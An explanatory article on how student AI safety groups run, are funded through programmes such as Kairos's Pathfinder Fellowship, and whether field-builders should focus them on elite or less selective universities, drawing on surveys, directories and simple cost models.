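# The spread of student AI safety groups beyond elite English-speaking universities

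## What student AI safety groups do and where they exist

A student AI safety group is a student-run university club that teaches and discusses the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and helps members start working on them. Hardly any existed before 2022. Most early groups grew out of clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and most were at highly selective universities in the United States and Britain. Students have since started groups at Dutch technical universities, at American state universities, and in Chile, India, Nigeria and Vietnam.

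Student AI safety groups are one form of field-building, which means bringing people, skills and institutions into AI safety rather than doing the research or policy work itself. Field-builders disagree about where to start new groups. Some would concentrate on top universities, some would reach many more universities, and others would rather build local communities that set their own agendas.

### What a group does in a term

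Organisers recruit at the start of term by writing to departmental mailing lists, putting up posters, taking a table at the club fair and offering free food. Lucy and Josh, who founded a group at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver in 2024, describe their recruitment in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*. More than 50 people came to a launch event with homemade sandwiches, and the founders accepted 32 of the 58 applicants for their first course. An established group can recruit on a larger scale. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, in Atlanta, received 244 applications in autumn 2025 and accepted about 80 people. More than half of them took part online, and about a quarter were not students.

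People usually apply for an introductory fellowship, which despite the name is an unpaid reading course, held over several weeks in small discussion groups. The common model is AGI Safety Fundamentals, which the AI governance researcher Richard Ngo first put together in January 2021. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of what people can do.) Each week, four to six participants do about two and a half hours of reading, then discuss it for an hour and a half with a facilitator. The original syllabus started with machine learning and the case for taking extreme risks seriously, then covered methods for training and supervising very capable systems, and ended with careers. Larger groups offer a policy course alongside the technical one.

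Many participants drop out. At Georgia Tech, the technical cohorts of 2025–26 ended at about half their starting size and the policy cohorts at about 85%. The organisers now suggest starting a technical cohort with 10 to 12 people so that five or six remain, and are considering moving the reading into the session because so many participants arrived without having done it. UBC kept more of its participants, perhaps because it provided dinner. Lucy and Josh also asked participants anonymously, at the first and last sessions, whether they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and the answers differed little. Josh had hoped for a large shift. The survey, with 22 responses at the start and 16 at the end, was too small to detect a smaller one.

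Many groups also run a small paper-reading group, either alongside the course or after it. UBC's weekly policy reading group drew about five people a session, and its facilitators spent two to four hours preparing each week. Georgia Tech's reading group for graduate students averaged eight people and led to one research project.

Projects are harder to run. UBC twice invited course participants to a short project sprint; nobody did a project the first time, and two people turned up the second. Georgia Tech sorted its course graduates into six teams with organisers as mentors, and expects a publishable result from two of them, both well behind schedule. The organisers blame a lack of time and a set-up that made it easy to say yes and then slack off. They have abandoned a separate scheme in which about 40 people worked through a programming curriculum for safety research with light supervision,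 because only two of them still work with the group. One of the University of Chicago group's organisers says, in a comment on *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, that the group has done better by using experienced organisers as research managers.

Clubs can rarely train researchers on their own, so they also direct members to outside programmes. *AI Safety Groups Resource Center*, a guide for organisers from Kairos, the nonprofit that funds and mentors most student groups, describes the usual path as reading, a course, some general experience, something like an internship, and then a full-time job. One common step is SPAR, a part-time remote programme that pairs beginners with research mentors. More than 15 members of the Georgia Tech group moved into paid fellowships or full-time jobs in AI safety in 2025–26, which the group calls an outlier year. Its organisers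 credit one-on-one conversations more than talks, and held about four a week with newcomers. A student whom one organiser recruited over dinner is now chief of staff at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do.

It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the groups. Nearly everyone at Georgia Tech who got into a competitive programme had shown an interest in AI safety early on, so the organisers may mostly have found people who were already interested. At UBC, Lucy and Josh know of about seven former participants who now work in the field, and guess that the group influenced some of them to do so. Neither university's group had a comparison group, which it would need to estimate how much its programme changed what participants went on to do.

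### What a group needs to survive

A student AI safety group first needs a founder, and founders are rare. In *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, Chin and Rodskog (2026) explain that a founder must know about AI safety at a university where no group teaches it, and must have heard that funding and mentoring exist. The student must also be willing to put in many hours, speak in public, and become "the AI safety person" on campus, usually alone. Chin and Rodskog now run the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for such students.

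Running a group with a co-organiser is less lonely and less risky. UBC's founders assembled a team of four by asking around at events and in online channels, and the team had grown to twelve by the end of the year. When Lucy left in the second semester for a research fellowship in London, the others took over her work.

Someone then has to take over the group. Lucy and Josh were in their final year and still found the handover hard; only one of their first 32 participants wanted to lead a discussion group the following term. Success makes this harder, because good organisers leave for jobs in the field. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* claims that the organisers have often had the most impactful careers of anyone in the groups, and advises them not to give up full-time research to do more organising. Groups do sometimes lapse: the effective altruism club at New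 York University was running AI safety activities in 2022, but by July 2026 the university was on Chin and Rodskog's list of strong universities without a group.

Running a group costs little. UBC spent most of its budget on food, at 10 to 13 Canadian dollars a meal, so dinner for 32 people over seven weeks would come to between 2,200 and 2,900 dollars. Finding a room can be as much trouble as finding money. The UBC founders avoided the paperwork of becoming an official club and then struggled all year to find venues. Georgia Tech's organisers got a free conference room by asking professors one by one. A mentor who has run a group before can teach a new founder how to handle these problems.

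### Kairos and the Pathfinder Fellowship

Until July 2025 many organisers got their funding from Open Philanthropy, the main philanthropic funder of AI safety field-building, which became Coefficient Giving later that year. Kairos, founded in mid-2024, ran a separate mentoring programme for organisers, which had begun at the Centre for Effective Altruism. On 22 July 2025 *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced that Kairos would take over the funding and merge it with the mentoring. Open Philanthropy said that it preferred to move its small grants elsewhere where it could, and that organisers had benefited from more active support than it could give. It still thought the groups' work extremely valuable, and Kairos promised funding at about the previous level. Effective altruism groups have to apply elsewhere.

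Pathfinder gives each new group $500 to start with, then a budget that the organisers draw up with their mentor. Mentors usually have at least a year's experience of running a group. Kairos asks them to hold three weekly one-hour calls, then monthly or bimonthly ones (*Apply as a Mentor*). Fellows also get workshops, the organisers' guide and a shared Slack workspace. Groups that have been through the programme can apply for money alone at any time of year, and Kairos aims to decide within a month.

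For students outside the United States, how Kairos' Pathfinder Fellowship delivers its funding may matter as much as the amount. A group that is not a legal entity can spend the money through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity that holds the funds and gives the organisers a card with a spending cap. The organisers therefore don't have to found an association or take a foreign grant into a personal bank account. The fellowship's calls are remote, and the application takes about an hour. In a testimonial on the *Pathfinder Fellowship* page, an organiser at Fundação Getulio Vargas in Brazil says he believes his group would not exist without the support. Kairos chose the testimonial to advertise the programme, so it is evidence of what the support can do for one group, not of its usual effect.

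In September 2026 Kairos announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work across all its programmes. It plans to pay regional organisers who would each serve several groups, and to start more groups at top universities.

### How many groups there are, and where

Counts of student AI safety groups use different units, so they do not form a single series. An informal tally in 2022 counted 16 university groups with significant AI safety activities, including effective altruism clubs that ran such activities. All 16 were in the United States, Britain or Canada. At the time, there were more than 80 effective altruism groups at universities. By November 2022 the estimate was about 30 groups with AI safety activities, and by 2024 organisers spoke of about 70.

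In autumn 2025, Kairos's Pathfinder programme had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. Kairos says the programme had grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100 by September 2026. One university can have several fellows, so at the autumn 2025 ratio, 100 organisers would represent about 80 universities. But the count of fellows leaves out experienced groups that receive only funding.

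The closest thing to a worldwide list of student AI safety groups is *Communities*, the directory on AISafety.com. In May 2026, it had entries for roughly 87 universities. It gives no totals by country, but readers can sort the entries by hand.

| Region | Universities with an entry (approximate) | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 38 | MIT, Ohio State, Berea College |
| Canada | 5 | Toronto, McGill |
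| United Kingdom | 6 | Oxford, Durham |
| Continental Europe | 20 | ETH Zurich, Groningen, Trieste |
| Latin America | 5 | Fundação Getulio Vargas, Universidad de los Andes |
| Africa | 3 | Lagos State, Ahmadu Bello |
| India | 2 | BITS Pilani, NIT Agartala |
| Rest of Asia | 5 | National Taiwan University, Singapore Management University |
| Australia | 3 | Melbourne, Queensland |

About 40% of these universities are outside the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia. The Netherlands has eight, more than Britain. All three African universities are in Nigeria. Even in the United States, Chin and Rodskog found groups at only 37 of the top 100 universities in July 2026.

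The directory both overcounts and undercounts groups. It lists BITS Pilani twice and keeps groups that have stopped, such as the one at Uppsala, whose organiser ran out of time. It also has entries for the University of Pennsylvania, the University of Southern California and Ohio State, which are all on Chin and Rodskog's list of universities that need a group. It omits the group at Turin, although one of that group's organisers has been through Kairos's mentoring, and the one Rodskog founded at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

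Groups outside the United States are probably the easiest to overlook. None of the African or Indian entries has a website, while all but six of the American ones do. The problem is not new. A commenter on *AISafety.community*, an earlier attempt at a list, had the names of about 40 university groups, most with no public presence online. The figure of over 100 in-person communities in *Bryce Robertson's Shortform* includes city meetups and shared offices as well as student groups.

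### What "elite" means

The universities on the 2022 list were mostly selective, nearly all taught in English, and many were within easy reach of a hub. A hub is a city where AI safety employers, funders and mentors cluster, such as the San Francisco Bay Area or London. A group can lack one of these advantages and still have the others, so the label "non-elite" can describe universities in quite different situations. Selectivity affects talent density, the share of students able and willing to do strong work in the field. Country and language affect which readings, facilitators and jobs are open to students. Distance from a hub affects how often they meet people who work in AI safety professionally.

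Sonoma State University, about an hour's drive north of San Francisco, teaches in English and admits most applicants. UBC is selective and English-speaking, but the founders of its student group knew of no visible AI safety community in Vancouver. They met the organisers who persuaded them to start the group at a three-day workshop in the Bay Area. Georgia Tech is a leading engineering school, and its student group is the largest AI safety organisation in Atlanta. The group's members travelled to Washington and Berkeley to meet people in the field. Group organisers also gathered in Berkeley for the workshop behind *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*.

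Outside the rich English-speaking countries, selective admissions, global prestige, teaching in English and closeness to an AI safety hub overlap even less. ETH Zurich admits any student with a Swiss academic school-leaving certificate, yet it ranks among the best universities in the world. Zurich also has a shared office for AI safety work. Lagos State University teaches in English but is thousands of kilometres from the nearest hub. The University of Trieste, an Italian public university, lacks ETH's global standing and is also far from a hub.

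The Indian Institutes of Technology, the University of Cape Town and Fundação Getulio Vargas are not among the universities where student AI safety groups began, but each is selective by its own country's standards. The Indian institutes admit undergraduates through a national examination that only a small fraction of candidates pass, and Cape Town regularly tops rankings of African universities. Both teach in English. Fundação Getulio Vargas teaches mainly in Portuguese, so a group there brings AI safety to a new country and a new language, but still draws on some of Brazil's most carefully selected students.

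## The case for concentrating on top universities

People planning effective altruism groups argued for concentrating on a few top universities before most student AI safety groups existed. Members of effective altruism groups might go on to work on global poverty, factory farming or pandemics as well as AI. Their reasons apply to AI safety groups only to the extent that the two kinds of group recruit similar students for similar careers.

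The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) made the case most fully when it launched its Campus Specialist programme. The programme offered organisers at least two years' employment to build up an effective altruism group at a focus university, one of fewer than twenty top-ranked universities to which CEA gave extra staff and money. Nearly all were in the United States or Britain, and CEA chose them mainly for their influential graduates, such as Nobel prizewinners, politicians and major donors.

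### Density, age and staying power

CEA started from the claim that problems such as existential risk need more talented, ambitious and altruistic people working on them full-time, and that hundreds of thousands of such people cluster at the world's top universities. Students are also at an age when they think hard about their values, and most will never again seriously consider so many careers. Claire Zabel, who had made tens of millions of dollars in grants to build the movement, told CEA she knew of nowhere else with "such a density of extremely gifted people" at the critical age for taking on new values and career plans, and that many of them would become very influential. She generally advised strong organisers to do this work rather than earn money to donate, even if they could donate more than $500,000 a year. Zabel was speaking as a longtermist, someone who gives great weight to how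 present actions affect the far future.

Density matters most if a few people account for most of what a field achieves, a pattern field-builders call heavy-tailed returns to talent. If one student in a hundred will do more good than the other 99 combined, an organiser gains far more by meeting that student than by doubling attendance.

To put a dollar value on such a student, CEA cited a rough estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that someone in one of the most valuable jobs creates millions of dollars of value a year. CEA assumed $2 million a year for 40 years, with a discount rate of 20%, and valued ten such people at about $80 million today. (The sum is $100 million if all ten start at once, and $83 million if they start a year later.) It believed that top campuses were already producing eight to ten such people a year. It also warned that the true value of a specialist's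 work was several times lower, because some of the students would have taken such jobs anyway.

On those assumptions, a much weaker campus would be worth staffing too. One such recruit a year is worth $8 million, a hundred times CEA's top starting salary for an inexperienced specialist in the United States ($80,000). If three in four recruits would have entered the field anyway, the return is still 25 times the salary. The value of recruits therefore justifies concentration only if something else is scarce, and CEA was short of organisers. It found few people who understood effective altruism deeply, could get others excited about ideas and were keen to start ambitious projects. Most of its focus universities had no specialist yet. If such organisers are few and willing to move, it makes sense to send them to the campuses with the most promising students.

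CEA also argued that a group has to be big enough to outlast its founders. Several members of Stanford's 2015 group went on to prominent careers in the movement, but they graduated and moved away, and the group became mostly inactive in 2016. For a few years its one active member ran some events but didn't get anyone new deeply involved. To address this, CEA proposed Campus Centres, which would be mature groups with dozens of engaged students, an office and full-time staff. It hoped to have one at a dozen or more top universities by 2024, each helping at least eight people a year start careers working on the most important problems.

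Stanford is an awkward example for this argument. Its group collapsed when a few friends left, even though the university is in the Bay Area and about as selective as any, so talented students alone were not enough to sustain the group. CEA proposed paid staff as the remedy, and they could sustain a group at a state university as well.

### What became of the focus universities

CEA later ended the Campus Specialist programme and the rest of its focus-university work, though it said it still thought the case for top universities was very strong. It referred organisers who wanted funding to Open Philanthropy, which had set up two fellowships partly to replace CEA's funding. Through one of them, the *University Organizer Fellowship*, Open Philanthropy gave about $6.8 million between 2022 and 2024 to people running or supporting student groups, including effective altruism and AI safety groups.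 Open Philanthropy then handed the effective altruism groups back to CEA. It kept the AI safety groups until Kairos took them over in 2025, but stopped paying stipends to part-time undergraduate organisers while continuing to pay graduate students and full-time organisers.

CEA returned to top universities with a smaller pilot programme. Joris, who ran its university groups team at the time, said his personal view was that most of the talented people the movement would want are not at these few institutions. He still thought it right to put some extra effort into them, now that CEA had general support for hundreds of organisers. His reason had as much to do with power as with talent, because he wanted to reach the small part of the population with outsized opportunities to shape the world. He estimated that the team spent about 20% of its time on the pilot universities and at least 30% on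 support for groups in general, which made its work much less concentrated than the Campus Specialist plan.

### The survey of 217 people

The main evidence for concentration is a survey Open Philanthropy ran in autumn 2020. Its staff asked well-connected advisers in AI safety, biosecurity, movement-building and a few other fields to recommend people whose careers looked especially valuable from a longtermist view. Zabel then applied her own judgement to the list. Of the 242 people invited, 217 filled in the questionnaire, which took around three hours and paid $200.

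Respondents rated 34 possible influences on their careers, including local and student groups. Open Philanthropy converted the ratings into "impact points". An influence received one point if it had "slightly helped" a respondent to have a positive impact, three if it had "helped" and ten if it had "helped a lot". Each respondent could answer "helped a lot" at most three times. Hindrances subtracted the same numbers of points. Staff also calculated a weighted version by multiplying each rating by a private estimate of how much good the respondent's career would do.

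Respondents mentioned 66 university and city groups. By Open Philanthropy's count, the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard earned between 40% and 55% of all the points that went to groups.

| Groups | Share of points | Share of weighted points |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |
| The other 11 universities in the top 15 | 12% | 8% |
| All other universities | 8% | 15% |
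| City groups and others outside universities | 36% | 24% |

Open Philanthropy chose the people it surveyed, and 61% of the respondents had studied at a top-15 university at some stage, close to the share of group points that went to groups at those universities (56%). For first degrees alone the figure was 44%, compared with about 15% in an open survey of effective altruists in 2019. Top universities may produce about three times their share of the most promising people, or well-networked advisers may have known more people from Oxford and Harvard than from anywhere else. The weights can't distinguish between these explanations, because they came from a small circle of advisers to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy said it expected to have missed many people doing valuable work, including some who weren't known to it or its advisers.

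The leading groups were also older. Some top universities had no group until 2016 or later, and Rose estimates in *Introduction & Takeaways* that most of the influences in the survey date from 2015 to 2018, so a group founded in 2017 had little time to earn points. Oxford's students also had more help nearby. CEA, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute all had offices in the city, so students could meet people who worked on these problems for a living.

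Prestige alone doesn't explain the results well, because most of the top 15's advantage came from four universities with long-established groups. The other 11 earned only 8% of the weighted points, about half as much as the universities ranked below the top 15. Open Philanthropy's top 15 did not include Berkeley, and moving it up would make those two shares nearly equal. There are many more universities in the lower category, so an average top-15 group probably still did better than an average group elsewhere.

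Rose, who ran the survey with Zabel, thought this suggested there might be room for much more impact at places like Princeton and MIT. But many MIT students had already entered the field without one of the leading groups. About 7% of respondents had been undergraduates there, against 8% each for Oxford and Cambridge, which have nearly three times as many undergraduates. Open Philanthropy calculated that an MIT undergraduate was about twice as likely to end up in the survey as one from Oxford or Cambridge. A stronger group at MIT might recruit even more students, or it might mostly recruit people who would have entered the field anyway.

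Impact points also don't measure value for money, because Open Philanthropy did not adjust them for the size or cost of each influence. The survey reached hardly anyone who had lost interest or been put off. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited, so a group's score partly reflects the effect of running the group on its organisers.

The results also made Open Philanthropy's staff less confident that a handful of programmes do nearly all the good. They had thought it plausible that a few community-building efforts mattered over 100 times more than others, but the best of the 34 influences scored about 40 times as many points as the worst. A few talented people could still achieve vastly more than the rest, but the survey is little independent evidence of that, because the staff and advisers guessed each person's value themselves.

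### The repeat in 2023

Open Philanthropy repeated the survey in 2023 with 329 respondents. Asya Bergal, who works on its capacity-building team, published some of the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). A quarter of respondents (82 people) named a university group, unprompted, as one of the four most important influences on their careers. University groups were the most common answer, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20%.

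Bergal did not break down the results for university groups by university, so the 2023 results strengthen the case for student groups in general but add no evidence on whether funding should go to those at top universities. They also have some of the same weaknesses as the first survey. The team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do this kind of work, and respondents may have thought first of programmes that the funder paid for. Most of the effects date from 2020 to 2022, when students usually came to AI safety through effective altruism.

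Bergal also collected accounts from nine people now doing work she considers valuable, and she says she picked them herself. Three had been part of the AI safety circle at Harvard, and two had been in effective altruism groups, one at Oxford and one at Cambridge. Adam Kaufman, now at the research organisation Redwood Research, thinks he probably wouldn't have considered a career in AI safety without being around smart people who were planning one. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, started out with a group of seven to ten people who met weekly in a Harvard dining hall. Older students noticed him and kept pushing him to apply for things, and he took over as director when they graduated, which made the group self-sustaining in the way CEA had in mind.

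This can also happen at universities other than Harvard. Ryan Kidd helped run the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland during his physics doctorate. He now directs MATS, one of the largest training programmes for AI safety researchers, and ranks the Queensland group first among the influences on his career.

### What a ninefold advantage would justify

One reader of CEA's announcement suggested a simple model for comparing top universities with others. Suppose that a third of the world's prizewinners studied at universities ranked 1 to 10, a third at those ranked 11 to 100, and a third at the rest. A university in the first tier would then have, on average, nine times as many prizewinners as one in the second, because the first tier has 10 universities and the second has 90. If there are about 30,000 universities in the world, one in the second tier would have, on average,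 about 300 times as many as one in the third.

The model is only partly based on data. Another reader had cited a US figure that about a third of Nobel prizes went to people with first degrees from outside the global top 100. The even split of the remaining two-thirds is an assumption. The model also compares universities rather than students, and many second-tier universities are much larger than the top ones.

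Now suppose that a group's value is proportional to the number of future prizewinners on its campus. Call the value of a first group at a top-tier university V and its cost C. A first group at a second-tier university is then worth V/9, and its cost can be called c. If neither university has a group, the second-tier one is the better use of money when

(V/9) / c > V / C, which means c < C/9.

It has to cost less than a ninth as much. If the top-tier university already has a group, the choice is different. Spending another C there adds only a fraction m of what the first group added, since the keenest students are already members. The second-tier group is then the better buy when

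(V/9) / c > mV / C, which means c/C < 1/(9m).

If a second-tier group costs the same as further spending at a top university, the second-tier group is the better use of money once the further spending yields less than a ninth of what the top university's first group yielded. If the further spending yields a third of what that first group did, the second-tier group is the better use of money when it costs less than a third as much as the further spending.

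The condition on cost is easy to meet if the top university gets a paid organiser and the other gets volunteers. CEA offered inexperienced specialists in the United States between $66,900 and $80,000 a year, and a ninth of that is roughly $7,400 to $8,900. The University of British Columbia group spent less than 3,000 Canadian dollars on dinners for 32 people over a seven-week course. A full-time organiser should get more done than volunteers. If that made the top group three times as productive, the second-tier group would have to run on about $2,500 to $3,000 a year, which would still pay for the dinners. When volunteers run both groups, though, the costs are much the same, and the top university is the better choice unless it already has a group.

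Nobody has measured how fast the returns to extra organising fall at a top university. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, in a memo that CEA quoted, strongly recommended organising to students at suitable universities whose groups had fewer than two full-time equivalents working on them. He evidently expected additional organisers to matter less after that. But many leading universities still have no AI safety group. The University of Pennsylvania, once one of CEA's focus universities, was on Chin and Rodskog's list of places that needed one in July 2026. The case for starting a first group still applies to a founder or funder who could go there.

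The ninefold figure would shrink if students at top universities were more likely to enter the field without help. If half of a top group's recruits would have entered anyway, and none of the other group's would have, the advantage would fall to four and a half times. The comparison is also more useful to funders and paid organisers, who can choose between campuses, than to a second-year student, who can usually start a group only where she is enrolled.

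The number of Nobel laureates may be the wrong measure anyway. Kairos argued in April 2026 that the biggest shortage in AI safety was no longer researchers but generalists, people who can start and run projects, and laureate counts are a poor guide to where to find them.

### Short timelines

Another argument for being selective is based on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI systems will reach a given level of ability. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, written in early 2025, starts from the possibility that AI will soon be able to do nearly all remote work, which would make human safety researchers largely obsolete. The essay quotes one forecast that gave this a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2027. On that timeline, a student who needs ten years to become a good researcher would be too late to contribute.

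The essay therefore advises groups to look first for graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years. It recommends selective training programmes and small gatherings over large events, partly because capable members attract other capable members. This advice favours universities with many doctoral students in machine learning and an existing group, because a new group spends much of its first year getting established. It does not tell organisers to ignore less selective universities.

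The preference for graduate students is open to doubt. A commenter on the essay pointed out that people with little experience in AI safety have often produced some of the best work, and thought that undergraduates would often look more promising over two years. Bergal, answering a similar question in 2026, said she had seen some university students start doing useful work less than a year after first getting involved. A less hopeful reader of her post guessed that perhaps half of the people who started studying or working on AI safety seriously in the following year would always lag behind AI systems in research ability, and said he would already give less priority to recruiting beginners. Others replied that much of the value lies outside research, in policy and in explaining the risks to people.

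Kairos has lowered its estimate of how long students take to have an impact. When it began in 2024, it estimated that the most talented people it supported would need one to three years, and it considered a major change of direction because of this. In September 2026 it put the figure at five to nine months for its most promising participants, who might be the top tenth in the mentoring programme SPAR and the top 30% in Pathfinder. Kairos thinks people now feel the urgency much more strongly. Some have dropped out of university or left well-paid jobs to move into the field.

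This estimate covers only people Kairos had already singled out, and it comes from the organisation's own observations, in an announcement that also advertised jobs. The announcement gives no figure for ordinary participants and no breakdown by university. If the estimate is roughly right, it removes the main reason to pass over undergraduates when timelines are short. It also weakens the case against starting new groups, because a good student recruited next autumn could be working in the field by the following summer. The estimate does not show where those students are most likely to be, and on that question Kairos still assumes that returns to talent are heavy-tailed.

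### Kairos's plans for groups

Kairos now intends to do more for student groups. It grew from three staff in January 2026 to 12 in September, and is setting up a team just for groups. The team will start more groups at top universities, pay regional organisers, and arrange for organisers to stay with other groups and learn from them. Kairos is also running six in-person workshops of about 30 people each between June and November, because it considers these the best way to get people who already know about AI safety working on it full-time.

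Kairos's record so far does not show which kind of university it is better to focus on. Kairos has identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after going through one of its programmes, and it believes a large fraction of them did so mainly because of its help. But it has not published which universities they attended. The figure also includes people who went through SPAR, a selective remote programme, and they may not have belonged to a student group.

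Paying for regional organisers changes the cost comparison in the prizewinner model. One full-time organiser shared among nine second-tier groups costs each of them a ninth of a salary. At that cost, they break even with a first group at a top university that has an organiser to itself, but only if they do as well on a few hours of help a week as the top group does with someone there every day. That is possible if volunteers can handle most of the work, but if a group needs someone on campus to recruit, lead discussions and keep it running through the summer, the single top university is the better choice.

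## The case for less selective universities, and how groups there have fared

The case for less selective universities begins with numbers. Top universities have a higher share of very able students, but they are small, and the majority of able students go elsewhere. Like the case for concentration, this argument comes largely from discussions of effective altruism groups in 2022, though several of the groups that have since tested it are AI safety groups.

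### Where able students study

The eight Ivy League universities enrolled less than 1% of American undergraduates in autumn 2022, according to federal figures that Pardue (2024) cites. *Most Ivy-smart students aren't at Ivy-tier schools*, by Aaron, a recent Georgetown graduate, compares scores on the SAT, an American admissions test marked out of 1600, to estimate how many strong students study elsewhere. The median student at Harvard and Princeton scored 1510, and at about 50 American colleges at least a quarter of students scored 1510 or higher. The University of Maryland, then 59th in a national ranking, admitted about half its applicants. A quarter of its students scored at least 1460, as did three-quarters of Harvard's.

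Further down the university rankings, the best students' scores fall slowly, the median score falls faster, and the weakest students' scores fall fastest. A large state university therefore has many students with scores like those of Harvard students, along with many more whose scores are lower.

Some of these students applied to the most selective universities and didn't get in. Aaron used admissions records from his own high school, a public school in a fairly wealthy area, to look at applicants from 2018 to 2021 who had scored in about the top 0.5% on an admissions test. Harvard, Princeton, Yale, MIT and Stanford each accepted at most 24% of these students who applied there. He guessed that about 35% of such students would get into at least one of the five if they applied to all of them.

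Other talented students never apply to elite universities. One reader noted that the University of Texas at Austin costs a Texan about $40,000 less than Rice University, the leading private university in the state, and has ten times as many students. The reader thinks private universities choose from a national pool of families willing and able to pay, while public universities sort students within each state. Recruiters who look only at private universities miss strong students at public ones. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who used to teach at MIT, meets undergraduates in Austin almost every year whom he would have been thrilled to have at MIT.

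The SAT, however, cannot distinguish very good students from exceptional ones. Another reader knew roughly 40 people who had attended academic Olympiad training camps or been finalists in research contests, and all but one or two went to top-ten universities. This sample is only one person's acquaintances, but it suggests that elite universities may have a much larger share of the most exceptional students than of the very good ones.

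Two of the readers then looked up where some unusually successful people had done their undergraduate degrees. Of the 32 people who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, over 20 years, six had attended a top-ten American university, 16 another American university, three Oxford or Cambridge, and seven a university elsewhere. Of 97 founders of start-ups worth more than $10 billion, 19 had attended a top-ten American university, 32 another American one, and 46 one abroad. The top ten produced far more of these people per student, but the other American universities produced more in total. The pattern may be changing, since half of the American founders under 35 had attended MIT or Stanford.

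How far this supports less selective universities depends on what the field needs. If it mainly needs a few dozen Olympiad-level researchers, organisers will find most of them at a handful of universities. But a much larger pool of students could become good engineers, policy staff or project managers.

### Eight large universities against the Ivy League

In *Should EA shift away (a bit) from elite universities?*, Lemien (2022) compared how many undergraduates effective altruism groups could reach at Ivy League universities and at larger ones. He called the post a rough idea that had taken him about 30 minutes. Groups at the eight Ivy League universities could reach about 63,000 undergraduates, or 8,000 each. Groups at the eight largest universities in the American top 50 could reach about 287,000, or 35,000 each. Those eight were Ohio State, Texas at Austin, Florida, Purdue, Illinois, Wisconsin–Madison,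 and the University of California's campuses in San Diego and Los Angeles.

Let the talent density of the Ivies be *p* and that of the large universities *q*. The two sets have the same number of talented students when

287,000 × *q* = 63,000 × *p*, which means *q*/*p* = 63,000/287,000 ≈ 0.22.

So the large universities match the Ivies in total talent if their talent density is about 22% of the Ivies'.

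The SAT figures give one rough estimate of the ratio. If every Ivy resembled Harvard, every large university resembled Maryland, and talented students were those who scored at least 1460, the Ivies would have about 47,000 talented students and the large universities about 72,000. Talented students would be a third as concentrated at the large universities as at the Ivies, well above the break-even ratio of 22%. A higher cutoff would lower the ratio, perhaps to far below 22%.

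Marcel D, who had tried to run an effective altruism group at the University of Mississippi, replied with a less favourable guess. He thought students inclined towards effective altruism, adjusted for how engaged they would become, were at least five times, and perhaps 10 to 20 times, as common at Ivy League universities as at large middle-tier ones.

| How many times denser the Ivies are | What the eight large universities are worth, in Ivy students |
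|---|---|
| 3 (SAT score of 1460 or more) | 96,000 |
| 4.6 (break-even) | 63,000 |
| 5 (low end of Marcel's guess) | 57,000 |
| 10 | 29,000 |
| 20 (high end of Marcel's guess) | 14,000 |

The large universities do worse across Marcel's whole range, though only slightly at the low end. But he was thinking of universities like Mississippi, which is less selective than any of Lemien's eight. He was also guessing how many students would be interested in effective altruism, a movement with its own vocabulary and a following among philosophy students. An AI safety group can recruit anyone curious about AI, and those students may be spread more evenly across universities.

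Marcel's other objection was that a group at a university five times the size does not reach five times as many people. It competes for attention with more clubs, especially fraternities and sororities, and its organisers don't have five times as many friends. The large universities are about 4.6 times the size of the Ivies. If reach grows only with the square root of enrolment, a group at one of them would reach 2.1 times as many students, and the break-even density would rise from 22% to 47%. The SAT estimate of a third would then be too low to break even. If reach did not grow with enrolment at all, the large universities would need the same density as the Ivies.

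Organisers can recruit selectively, though. A talk on AI risk attracts people who already like technical arguments, and an organiser can narrow the search further by department. Carnegie Mellon is much stronger in computer science than in most other subjects, and Marcel suggested judging campuses by how competitive their machine learning programmes are. Many large universities also have an honours college, a selective programme with its own admissions and often its own newsletter and scholarships. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* reports that mailing lists for particular degrees and subjects brought in more people for the effort than anything else organisers at Georgia Tech tried. An organiser at Ohio State, which has 46,000 undergraduates, could reach the computer science students by asking a departmental secretary to forward an email.

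Lemien's calculation also leaves out graduate students, because he understood that effective altruism groups focused on undergraduates. AI safety groups often do not have this focus. For example, only about 70 of the roughly 170 people the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative accepted onto its courses in 2025–26 were undergraduates. Counting graduate students would raise the totals for both sets of universities, but it is hard to say which would rise more.

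Lemien did not want to abandon the Ivies. If they were getting 80% of the resources, he would have cut their share to 60%, or at least started groups at a couple of large universities and watched them for two years.

### New campuses and new perspectives

The prizewinner calculation could favour a first group at a second-tier university, especially if curious students there would otherwise have to find the subject online and pursue it alone. Minh Nguyen, another of Lemien's readers, thought it would be odd for a young movement to settle for the top 1% of institutions just because they had responded first. That is a reason to try new campuses, although a neglected campus may also be unreceptive.

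Nguyen also argued that a movement trying to solve humanity's problems needs people who have seen more of them. Selective universities draw many of their students from wealthy families, and critics of elitism in effective altruism have complained that the people deciding how best to help the world are often those who need help least. A field that recruits mostly computer scientists from a few universities could similarly overlook how AI affects small firms, state governments and ordinary workplaces.

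In *AI Safety Capacity Building in the US Deep South*, Richter describes teaching management at Auburn University at Montgomery, a minority-serving university in Alabama. Each term, 25 to 30 students there build AI agents for local businesses and deal with the results, including unexpected changes to workflows and systems that do something other than what the client specified. Richter thinks that such students could do useful work on corporate liability, regulation and the incentives inside AI companies, but that existing courses assume a technical background. He planned to ask Coefficient Giving for about $160,000 over 18 months.

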